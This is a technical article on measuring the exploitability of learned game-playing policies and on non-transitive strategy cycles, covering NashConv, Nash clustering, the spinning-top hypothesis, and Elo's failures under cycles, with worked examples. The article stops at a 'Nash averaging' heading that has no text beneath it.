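# Non-transitive strategy cycles and measuring the exploitability of learned policies

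## Strategies, best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much it can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers use this measure mainly for two-player games such as poker, where a program may do well against every opponent in a test set and still have a weakness that none of them exploited. Exploitability matters most in games with non-transitive cycles, which are sets of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. In such games, a win over one opponent is weak evidence that a strategy will beat another.

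Winning every test match doesn't show how badly a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions, usually one that a neural network has learned) could lose to an opponent it has never met. ByteRL, a program for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, won the game's 2022 competition by a large margin. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, then trained an exploiter, an opponent built only to beat one fixed policy. With the cards drawn from 32 fixed pools, the exploiter won 90.4% of its games in the battle stage, a loss for ByteRL that nobody could have predicted from the competition results.

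### Games, strategies and values

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. The function u(π₁, π₂) gives player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses strategy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂, so player 2 receives −u(π₁, π₂) on average. The two positions are called seats, and the rules may favour one of them, such as the one that moves first.

A pure strategy fixes one action for every information state, which is everything a player knows when it must choose, namely its own observations and past actions. A player using a mixed strategy randomises, either by drawing a pure strategy before the game or by drawing an action separately at each decision. The two methods are equivalent for a player that forgets nothing. Neural networks usually randomise at each decision, since they output a probability for each action.

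A payoff matrix gives the average result of every listed strategy against every other. For rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, player 1's payoffs are:

| Player 1 / Player 2 | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and possibly randomised, from which no player gains by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out, this coincides with playing for the best worst case:

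max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂) = v

The number v is the game value. Player 1 can guarantee an average of v whatever the opponent does, and player 2 can guarantee −v. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero by symmetry, but many games favour one player. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed a value of about 0.667 for the first player in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which is noughts and crosses with the opponent's marks hidden. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a similar game about connecting two edges of the board, the value is 1, so the first player can always win.

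A best response is a strategy that wins the most against a fixed policy. The fixed policy acts as part of the environment, so finding a best response is a one-player problem, which a computer can solve exactly in small games. There is always a pure best response, because a mixed strategy's expected result is a weighted average of the results of the pure strategies it mixes, and therefore can't be better than the best of them.

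### The measure

Each seat has a loss against its best response, counted from the game value:

δ₁ = v − min over σ₂ of u(π₁, σ₂)

δ₂ = max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, π₂) − v

Here σ₁ and σ₂ range over every strategy open to the opponent in that seat. NashConv is the sum of the two losses, and exploitability is half of it:

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂ = max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, π₂) − min over σ₂ of u(π₁, σ₂)

Exploitability = NashConv / 2

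The game value v cancels in the sum, which is convenient because finding v is in general as hard as solving the game. The result is the average amount a worst-case opponent wins per game if it plays half its games in each seat. It is zero exactly when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and then no opponent can do better than tie on average over alternating seats.

Measuring a policy's exploitability in only one seat requires v again, as in the one-seat definition in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023). In Dark Hex, a perfect first player wins every game, so δ₂ = 1 − 1 = 0 for any policy in the second seat. Even a policy that moves at random therefore counts as unexploitable.

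Published exploitability figures aren't always directly comparable, because papers define the term differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a standard software library for games research, divides NashConv by the number of players, as do Timbers and colleagues. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum, so its figure for the same policy is twice as large. Below, exploitability always means the halved figure.

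### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Take a policy that plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent has three pure replies:

- Rock ties with rock, loses to paper and beats scissors: −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1.
- Paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors: 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.
- Scissors lose to rock, beat paper and tie with scissors: −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2.

Paper is the best response. The game is symmetric, so the policy loses 0.3 from either seat; NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability 0.3.

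Against a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These payoffs sum to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the policy is exploitable. All three are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3, so the uniform mixture is the only strategy with zero exploitability. A policy that always plays rock has the maximum exploitability, 1, because it loses every round to paper. Its best response, always playing paper, also has exploitability 1 because it loses every round to scissors.

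The uniform mixture is safe, but it can't take advantage of weak opponents. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured how much it misses in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, using 43 programs from old competitions, some of them deliberately weak. In matches of 1,000 rounds, the uniform player averaged 0.00 points, while the best program, which tried to predict its opponents, averaged 288.15.

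Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because every reply to the uniform mixture does equally well. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, point out that in more complex games even tying with an equilibrium strategy may be difficult, and that such a strategy wins when opponents choose badly. They add that a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent generally becomes exploitable too, because the opponent can change strategy at any time.

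Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is the better player.

### Why match wins do not bound exploitability

A match result estimates u for one pair of strategies. Exploitability depends on the worst result over all possible opponents, and the average result over any test set can be much higher than that. Even very good opponents in the test set may be poor at finding weaknesses.

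Timbers and colleagues give an example in Leduc poker, a toy version of the game small enough for exact calculation. They trained a policy with A2C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched it against a policy from CFR+, a method that converges to equilibrium. The A2C policy lost 0.72 chips a game, a clear but moderate defeat. Its exploitability was 2.39, slightly worse than the 2.37 of a player that picks its actions at random. A best response does more damage than a near-equilibrium opponent because it steers the game towards the policy's mistakes instead of only benefiting from those that happen to come up.

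The order of a league table can also differ from the order of worst cases. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, trained policies for a small version of Battleship by five methods, played them against one another, and then trained opponents to exploit each. Two of the methods, MMD and RNaD, are published algorithms for such games. "Replay" reuses old games in training, and "with model" means that the policy practised partly inside a learned simulation of the game. Averaging each method's four win rates and halving the reported NashConv gives:

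| Method | Mean win rate against the other four | Exploitability found |
|---|---|---|
| RNaD with model | 61.9% | 0.585 |
| RNaD | 53.2% | 0.578 |
| MMD with model | 47.8% | 0.409 |
| RNaD with replay | 47.6% | 0.612 |
| MMD | 39.6% | 0.511 |

The method that beat all four rivals was the second most exploitable, and the one that lost to all four was harder to exploit. The exact order is not very reliable, because many of the ranges across training runs overlap and a longer search might have found stronger exploits against any of the policies. The more reliable finding is that the two columns do not match closely.

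Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found something similar with ByteRL. An agent that looks ahead during play was nearly even with ByteRL, scoring 50.5% against it. A trained exploiter won 61.9% of its games against the new agent and 90.1% against ByteRL. The comparison is loose because Rubin used different search settings in the match and in the attack, but a gap of 28 percentage points is large. Superhuman programs can also be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat the Go program KataGo in more than 97% of games without playing Go well.

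### When a player has to randomise

In chess or Go, both players see everything and move in turn, and reasoning backwards from the end of the game yields an equilibrium in pure strategies. Games with hidden information or simultaneous moves may have no such equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first and conceals the choice. If player 2 could see it, player 2 would win every round by following a fixed rule. When the choice is concealed, an opponent can learn and beat any fixed action by either player, so only random play is safe.

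Concealment does not always make randomness necessary. The first player's certain win in Dark Hex needs none, because if a mixture wins every game against every opponent, so does each pure strategy in it. Where randomness is necessary, the choice of training method matters. Rudolph and colleagues note that some learning algorithms cannot represent a randomised policy, which rules out low exploitability in many games. Others can represent one but fail to settle on it. Holeček and Lisý started REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, exactly at the uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors, and it drifted away in all ten runs.

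### More players, or partly shared interests

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average over alternating seats. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show how this guarantee fails in other games. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out an equilibrium separately and take their own place in it, the three points will probably not be evenly spaced, and some player will end up too close to another. Facebook AI wrote in a post on Pluribus that, with more than two players, one can lose even when playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

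The same problem can arise with two players if their interests partly coincide. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left and also if both keep right. If each follows a different equilibrium, they crash. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

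Computing an equilibrium also gets harder. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard equilibrium-finding method for poker, has been proven to converge only in two-player zero-sum games. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) recounts that the method came close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny game, but not in three-player Leduc poker.

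With more than two players, NashConv is still the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. A score of zero still means the strategies form an equilibrium, but it no longer limits how much a player can lose, because two opponents may change strategies together. A tester can recover a guarantee by treating all the other players as a single adversary whose gain is the policy's loss. This bound is valid but often far too pessimistic when the other players aren't trying to do harm.

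### Lower and upper bounds

In a large game nobody can check every opponent, so exploitability has to be bracketed. Let e₁ and e₂ be any two opponents that a tester has actually played against the policy, one in each seat. Then

½ [u(e₁, π₂) − u(π₁, e₂)] ≤ Exploitability ≤ B

The left side is a lower bound on exploitability because an opponent has won that much from the policy. The right side is an upper bound, a number B with a proof that no opponent can win more. A certificate is a checkable argument that exploitability in a stated game does not exceed a stated number.

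The earlier policy that plays rock with probability 0.5 shows the difference. A tester who tries only rock and scissors loses an average of 0.1 and 0.2 a round, which gives no information about exploitability because it is never negative. Paper wins an average of 0.3 a round, so exploitability is at least 0.3. To show that it is also at most 0.3, the tester must know that there is no fourth reply and that no mixture of the three does better than the best of them.

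Tests of ByteRL show that a small lower bound on exploitability may not mean a policy is hard to exploit. Haluška and Schmid's exploiter won 90.4% of games against ByteRL with 32 card pools, but only 54.2% with 1,024. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, so its average score fell from about 0.81 a game to about 0.08, assuming the seats were evenly shared. ByteRL's policy was the same in both tests. The more likely explanation is that the exploiter had a harder task to learn and limited training, though the win rate alone cannot settle this. Because the bound depends on the effort put into finding an exploit, Holeček and Lisý restrict comparisons between their figures to policies that faced the same search effort.

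Playing a policy against a group of existing opponents also gives a lower bound on its exploitability, though usually a looser one. Among the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs of Lanctot and colleagues, each program's worst defeat within the group averaged 316.1 points per 1,000 rounds. Training a separate opponent against each program raised the average to 420.3. Sampling error can also push such estimates above the true value. The uniform player, whose true exploitability is zero, came out at 9.31, partly because the largest of many noisy averages tends to be too high. A measured lower bound therefore needs a margin of error, and preferably a fresh set of games against the opponent that did best. A failed attack does not lower the upper bound, however long it ran.

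## Testing a game for rock-paper-scissors cycles

In some games, one rating per player determines every result, as the Elo rating system assumes of chess. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows that in such a game, any small change that helps a policy against one opponent helps it against all of them. In games where strategies beat one another in a cycle, a policy can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another. Checking for cycles first therefore helps a tester judge how far to trust results against a set of test opponents.

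### Building the payoff matrix

A tester can rarely list every strategy in a game. Even Tic-Tac-Toe has more than 10^567 pure strategies that behave differently (Czarnecki et al., 2020, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*). The test therefore starts from a sample, in which every strategy plays every other, taking each seat equally often. A sample of 1,000 strategies has 499,500 pairs. The average results fill a payoff matrix, which researchers call an empirical game because it stands in for the full one. Alternating seats makes the matrix antisymmetric, so if strategy i wins an average of 0.3 from strategy j, then j wins −0.3 from i.

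Here is a made-up sample of six strategies, small enough to work through by hand. Each entry is the row strategy's average result against the column strategy. For simplicity, one strategy in each pair wins every game.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
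| E | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

### Counting three-cycles

To count cycles, replace every positive entry with 1 and everything else with 0. Call the result W, the "beats" matrix. Each diagonal entry of W³ is the number of ways to start at a strategy, step three times from a winner to a loser, and arrive back at the start. That is the number of three-cycles through the strategy. Adding up the diagonal (the trace) counts each cycle once for each of its three members, so

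number of three-cycles = trace(W³) / 3

In the example, the diagonal of W³ is 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0. The trace is 6, so there are two cycles. In one, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The other has E in place of D. A is in no cycle because it never loses, and F is in none because it never wins.

If every pair has a winner, a sample with no three-cycles has no longer cycles either. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P. If R beats P, then P, Q and R form a three-cycle. If P beats R, then P, R and S form one. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a three-cycle. It fails when P and R can tie, so a sample with many ties needs a search for longer cycles too. Dividing the traces of W⁴ and W⁵ by four and five gives the number of cycles of those lengths, but from W⁶ onwards the trace also counts walks that repeat a strategy, such as those that go twice round a triangle. Finding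 the longest cycle is computationally hard in general.

A count of three-cycles, which statisticians call circular triads, means little without a baseline. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) treats a large number of them as a sign that no single ranking summarises the results well. If coin tosses decided every pairing, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three games form a cycle. The six strategies in the example make 20 triples, so chance would produce five cycles on average, compared with the two in the example.

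By the same arithmetic, noise will make three equally strong strategies appear to form a cycle about a quarter of the time, however many games they play, unless they tie exactly. A tester should count a cycle only if each of its three wins is larger than the margin of error. Another option is to use the size of the wins as well as their direction. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) compares the part of the matrix that ratings can explain with the cyclic part that they can't. In its simulations, the more cyclic games needed more samples before the estimate matched the true value.

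### Nash clusters

Counting cycles doesn't show at what level of skill they occur, so Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering. They treat the matrix as a game in which each player picks one of the sampled strategies, possibly at random, and find a Nash equilibrium. The strategies with positive probability in the equilibrium form the first cluster. They then remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of what remains, and repeat until no strategies are left. The order of the clusters measures strength, and the size of each is meant to measure the amount of cycling at that strength.

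In the example, A beats every other strategy, so it forms the first cluster alone. Among the other five, the equilibrium gives B, C and D probability 1/3 each. E beats B but loses to C and D, so it averages (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 against this mixture and is excluded from the cluster. The clusters are {A}, {B, C, D}, {E} and {F}. E is in a later cluster than B despite beating it because the ordering applies only to whole clusters. Each cluster's mixture is an equilibrium among all the strategies that remain when the cluster is formed, so no strategy in a later cluster can beat it on average.

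Clusters depend on margins, which the cycle count does not measure. Suppose E still beats B every time, but all the other results among B, C, D and E shrink to an average margin of 0.2. The winner of each pairing is unchanged, so there are still two three-cycles. But E now earns (1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = +0.2 against the even mixture of B, C and D, so that mixture is no longer an equilibrium. The new equilibrium plays B with probability 1/7, C with 5/7 and E with 1/7, and D drops to the next cluster.

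Ties can also make a cluster large when it contains no cycles. If two strategies tie with each other and beat all the others, either one alone is an equilibrium, and so is any mixture of the two. Czarnecki and colleagues always use the most evenly spread equilibrium (the one with maximum entropy) because it is unique, and this puts both strategies in the cluster. They acknowledge that this choice may make the top of their picture wider than necessary. *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (2025) notes that all the strategies of a symmetric zero-sum game can be indispensable only if their number is odd. An even number of members is therefore a sign of such a case, because the cluster must contain a strategy that some equilibrium does not use.

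### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues used these tools to test the claim that, in games people play for enjoyment, cycling is most common among strategies of middling strength. Such games reward practice, so they must have a strong transitive component, in which better players mostly beat worse ones. They also allow many styles, and players of similar skill can have styles that counter one another. The researchers expected style to matter less as players improve, and they expected little cycling among strategies that lose to nearly everyone. A plot with strength on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling on the horizontal axis would then be narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top.

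The researchers generated 2,000 deterministic strategies for each of eight small board games: Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Hex on 3×3, Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4, Connect Four, Tic-Tac-Toe, and a version of Tic-Tac-Toe in which completing a line loses. The strategies came from tree search, in which a program looks ahead through possible moves. Some programs searched to a fixed depth of between 0 and 9 moves, and others used Monte Carlo tree search with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations per move. Some of the fixed-depth programs tried to lose, which added very weak strategies to the sample. Each setting was run with 50 random seeds to produce varied strategies. Every pair of strategies played twice, swapping seats for the second game. Removing strategies with identical results left about 1,000 per game.

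The ninth matrix came from 900 agents that DeepMind produced while training AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league of competing agents. All nine matrices showed the expected shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength. The paper treats the AlphaStar result with caution because none of the agents tried to lose, so there was no obvious reason for the clusters to shrink among the weakest agents. They probably shrank because later agents trained to beat the earliest ones, which never trained against them. The matrix therefore reflects AlphaStar's training as much as StarCraft itself.

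The study also included games that should not look like spinning tops. In the Elo game, 1,000 players have ratings between 0 and 2,000, and the ratings determine every result, so there are no cycles. In the Disc game, each strategy is a point (x, y) in a circle, and point i's payoff against point j is yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ. Each point beats the points on one side of the line through it and the centre, so the strategies form cycles around the centre.

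The Disc game also shows how much a test's result can depend on the sample. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that a disc game is fully cyclic if the centre lies inside the region that the sampled points span, and fully transitive if it lies outside. A tester who sampled only one half of the disc would therefore find a perfect ranking, even though the full game is one large cycle. Bertrand and colleagues also show how to split any payoff matrix, after a change of scale, into a sum of disc games, of which at most one is transitive. If the largest is the transitive one, they count the game as mainly transitive. They think most real games are mainly transitive, even where Elo ratings predict the results badly.

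In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides a number of units among several fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. With ten units and five fields, an even spread of (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) loses by three fields to two against (3, 3, 3, 1, 0). That allocation loses by two to one, with two fields tied, against (5, 4, 0, 1, 0), which loses by three to two against the even spread. Colonel Blotto broke the pattern in a different way in the experiment, with clusters that kept growing as strategies got stronger. The fields are interchangeable, so a good player has to spread its choices over every rearrangement of an allocation to remain unpredictable.

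### How many opponents a learner needs

Czarnecki and colleagues then tested how cycles affect learning. They started with a population of the k weakest strategies in a sample. At each step they replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the current population on average. With a small population, the process kept cycling in all the real games. Above a critical size, which differed between games, it reached the strongest strategies in almost every run. A population of one was enough in the Elo game, and no size worked in the Disc game.

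The clusters may explain why population size matters. If a population contains a complete cluster, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher cluster, because the complete cluster's equilibrium mixture doesn't lose on average to any strategy at its own level or below. If the population covers only part of a cluster, the newcomer may just be the next strategy in the cycle. The experiment doesn't match this argument exactly, because its newcomers only had to beat the population on average.

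### Why long cycles exist

The experiments covered small boards, but Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that enormous cycles exist in full-sized games. Their proof concerns n-bit communicative games, in which each player can send the other n bits through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. For any table of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number), such a game contains strategies that produce exactly that table.

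The proof shows how to build them. Each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its first moves so that the players can identify each other's strategies. They then look up the result that the table prescribes for that pair and cooperate to produce it. The table can prescribe any set of results, including a cycle. For example, every strategy can beat all those with lower numbers, except that the last loses to the first. Then the first beats the last, the last beats the one before it, and so on down to the second, which beats the first.

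Tic-Tac-Toe is 5.58-bit communicative, so any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies is possible. In Go, the players can split the 19×19 board into two halves of 180 points and leave the centre empty. Each player fills its own half, and the order in which it places its stones encodes the number of its strategy. There are 180! possible orders, more than 2^1000. After 360 moves only the centre point is free, and Black either wins by playing there or resigns, whichever the table requires. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. For ten minutes of a modern video game, at 60 small movements a second, the same method gives 36,000 bits.

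The figures are lower bounds and can be far too low. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because it has no spare moves for signalling, yet all its strategies form a cycle. The paper also describes a short guessing game with 161 pure strategies. The theorem guarantees tables of only four strategies in that game, but its largest clusters had 40 members.

No sensible player would use the strategies in the proof. A Go program that fills half the board in a coded order, then resigns because its opponent's code calls for it, would lose to any ordinary player who ignored the code. Such strategies aren't designed to lose either, so Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top. They accept that the theorem does not prove this shape. It shows that a game with room for signalling has many cycles, but it does not show where those cycles lie.

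### Human players

Strategies from a search program may differ from those of people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected over one billion records of human games from the chess sites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month, built a payoff matrix, and applied both the cycle count and Nash clustering. In every year from 2013 to 2020 on Lichess, and in 2019 on the other site, the number of cycles and the cluster sizes peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700. Many players complain of getting stuck in that range, and Sanjaya et al. suggest this may be because it contains so many styles that counter one another.

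The difficulty is that no two people play all their games against each other, so the matrix can't have individual players as its rows. Sanjaya and colleagues sorted players into narrow bands of rating and treated each band as one strategy. The entry for two bands is the average result of the games between their members, with equal weight on each colour. Where the sample contained no games between two bands, they filled the gap with the result that the ratings predict:

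expected result = 2 / (1 + 10^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400)) − 1

Here r₁ and r₂ are the midpoints of the bands.

Each band averages over many players, which hides differences in style. If attacking players rated 1500 beat defensive players rated 1500, the matrix can't show it, because both are in the same row. A cycle between bands requires a lower-rated band to beat a higher-rated one on average, and rating systems make that unlikely by adjusting players' ratings after each game. Random error could produce many of the cycles that still appear. A player with a 20-point advantage should average only about 0.06 a game, and it takes around 1,200 games for that average to be two standard errors above zero. A year of the Lichess sample has 1.44 million games, but they are split among all pairs of bands, and most are between players of similar strength.

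Filling the gaps adds another bias. Results predicted from ratings can never form a cycle, and there are more gaps at the top and bottom of the scale, where there are fewer players. Cycles can therefore appear only where there are plenty of games. Both cycling and the number of players peak between 1300 and 1700, which Sanjaya and colleagues read as a link between cycling and the difficulty of improving, but the method could produce at least some of this overlap in a game with no cycles. More games in the middle should also reduce random error there, which works in the opposite direction, so the size of the effect is hard to guess. A simple control would settle the question by simulating the same number of games between the same bands from ratings alone and checking whether a spinning top still appears. The study doesn't report such a control.

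*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the same grouping by rating and rule for gaps. It found the same shape, but from only a little over 10,000 games. Even with 30 rating bands, there would be 435 pairs of bands and an average of 23 games per pair, which is far too few to tell which of two neighbouring bands is stronger.

Their other evidence avoids the grouping problem. They compared three versions of a program from a single training run. The first beat the second with probability 0.62, the second beat the third with probability 0.54, and the third beat the first with probability 0.63. (The text gives the wrong pair for the last result, but only this reading makes a cycle.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If the number was close to 100, a player would score 54% or better against an equal opponent about one time in four,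 so the second version's advantage over the third is doubtful.

### When the method makes the shape

Some of the narrowing at both ends is simple arithmetic. Every three-cycle through a strategy contains one opponent that it beats and one that beats it, so the number of cycles can't exceed the number of opponents it beats multiplied by the number that beat it. This limit is highest for a strategy that beats half the field. For one that beats 95% of its opponents, the limit is only 19% as high. Any plot of three-cycles against win rate, such as Li and colleagues' plot for Xiangqi, therefore has to be narrow at both ends, whatever the game. Nash clusters are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

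Clusters can still form a spinning top by chance, as Czarnecki and colleagues demonstrate in an appendix. They drew the skill of each of 1,000 imaginary strategies from a bell curve, then added a random number to the result of each pairing. This produced a spinning top because most of the strategies had middling skill, and so random results had the most opportunities to form cycles at that level. They present this as a simple model of real games, but it is also a reason for caution, because the shape can come from a little noise and a concentration of strategies at middling skill, without any styles of play. When they added noise to the perfectly transitive Elo game, its clusters grew too.

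Sampling strategies that are too similar can also hide cycles. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, study games in which the payoff varies smoothly with a strategy's traits. Between two similar strategies, the result is approximately a difference in ratings plus a small cyclic term. If the spread of the population halves, the average squared size of the rating part falls to a quarter, and the average squared size of the cyclic part falls to a sixteenth or less. A sample of close relatives, such as neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, can therefore look like a clean hierarchy even if the game has many cycles.

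No direct replication of the nine-game experiment is known from 2025 or 2026. For now, the case for the spinning top rests mainly on the eight small board games, where the results are exact for the strategies sampled, and less on the human data.

### Do cycles fade at the top?

In games such as chess and Go, where both players see everything and move in turn, the strongest strategies don't form cycles. A pure equilibrium strategy never loses overall when players alternate seats, so it can't be part of a cycle. For Tic-Tac-Toe, Czarnecki and colleagues restricted the players to programs that search to a given depth and recalculated how many bits such players could exchange. The guaranteed cycle length fell quickly as the depth increased, which is some evidence that cycling declines as play approaches the top. This analysis covers whole classes of strategies instead of a sample, but a lower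 guarantee doesn't prove that there are fewer cycles.

Cycles can also include the strongest strategies. In the sample for 3×3 Go, even the strongest strategies formed clusters with more than one member. On the full board, as Cebra and Strang point out, the exploiters that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs. KataGo easily beats amateurs, so one of the strongest players in existence is part of a three-cycle. A sample of tree-search programs with different depths and seeds is unlikely to contain such exploiters, so an empirical game may have a narrow top only because the sample lacked them.

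In games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, cycles can persist even among the strongest strategies. If a game has no unbeatable pure strategy, every pure strategy loses to some other one. A path that moves from each strategy to one that beats it must eventually return to a strategy it has already visited, because there are finitely many, and that closes a cycle. Blotto's growing clusters are consistent with this. So are the results for Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one hidden card per player, in which the 64 pure strategies that Czarnecki and colleagues tested behaved much like those of Blotto. Cebra and Strang reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their cyclic term shrinks faster than the rating term in most places, but not around an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, where no small change of strategy brings an immediate gain. A population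 that settles there can keep its cycles however similar its members become.

These results apply to pure strategies. A randomised policy can avoid the cycle by playing the equilibrium mixture itself. Czarnecki and colleagues treat neural networks as pure strategies, arguing that trained networks tend to become almost deterministic, and leave randomised policies to later work. That simplification probably matters little in Go, but in poker or Blotto some opponent can always beat a deterministic policy, however highly it ranks in the sample.

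## Ranking agents when strategies form cycles

League tables usually rank agents by average win rate or Elo rating. Both depend on which agents are included, and when strategies form a cycle, that choice can determine the ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three agents, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in about 99% of games. The paper records results as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 99% win rate becomes 4.6, 50% becomes zero and 1% becomes −4.6. Each agent's win and loss cancel out, so all three average zero.

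Now add a second copy of C:

| | A | B | C₁ | C₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | +4.6 | +4.6 | +1.15 |
| C₁ | +4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | +4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now looks like the best agent and A the worst, although neither has changed how it plays and A still beats B in 99% of games. Average win rates change in the same way: A's falls from 50% to 34%, and B's rises to 66%.

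Elo ratings have the same problem. If all pairs play equally often, the ratings settle at values where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the three-agent cycle, all three agents get the same rating, so Elo predicts that each pair will split its games evenly, although the games are almost completely one-sided. Adding the second copy of C puts A about 90 points below C and B about 90 points above it. Elo then predicts that B will beat A in 74% of games, but B wins only 1%.

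Balduzzi and colleagues found a real cycle among eight Go programs. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that used a network to evaluate positions won 70% of its games against a version that used a network to suggest moves. The move-suggesting version won every game against a rival program, Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the position-evaluating version. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted win rates of 41%, 67% and 42% for the winners of these three pairings, in that order, so the predicted favourite was wrong in two of them.

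Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time when the pool has one agent of each kind, but only 63% when it has ten copies of B. A training run saves many nearly identical versions of a policy, so a tester can easily fill a pool with copies by accident.

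### The transitive and cyclic parts of a matrix

Balduzzi and colleagues explain these failures by splitting the matrix in two. Let Lᵢⱼ be the log-odds that agent i beats agent j, and let rᵢ be the average of row i, including the zero for i against itself. Then

Lᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Kᵢⱼ

The first term is the transitive part, a difference between two ratings. The remainder K is the cyclic part, and each of its rows averages zero. Ratings can reproduce every win probability only if K is zero everywhere, which is the case exactly when

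Lᵢⱼ + Lⱼₖ + Lₖᵢ = 0

for every three agents. For A, B and C the sum is 4.6 + 4.6 + 4.6 = 13.8.

A nonzero sum doesn't prove that there is a cycle. In the example with win rates of 55%, 52% and 90%, the sum is about −1.9, although A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The agents have a clear order, but no set of ratings reproduces all three win rates. Bertrand and colleagues draw this distinction between transitive and additive games.

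The split between the transitive and cyclic parts also depends on which agents are in the pool. With the original three agents, the matrix is entirely cyclic. Adding a copy of C raises the transitive part to a tenth of the sum of squared entries, even though the original three have not changed.

One remedy is to keep the ratings and add an approximation of the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues give each agent two extra numbers, x and y, and predict log-odds of rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. The added term has the same form as the payoff in the Disc game. For the two AlphaGo versions and Zen, this method picked the right favourite in all three pairings, with predicted win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%. It improves predictions but doesn't produce a single ranking, and Lanctot and colleagues note that it can still be manipulated by adding copies of agents.

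### Nash averaging
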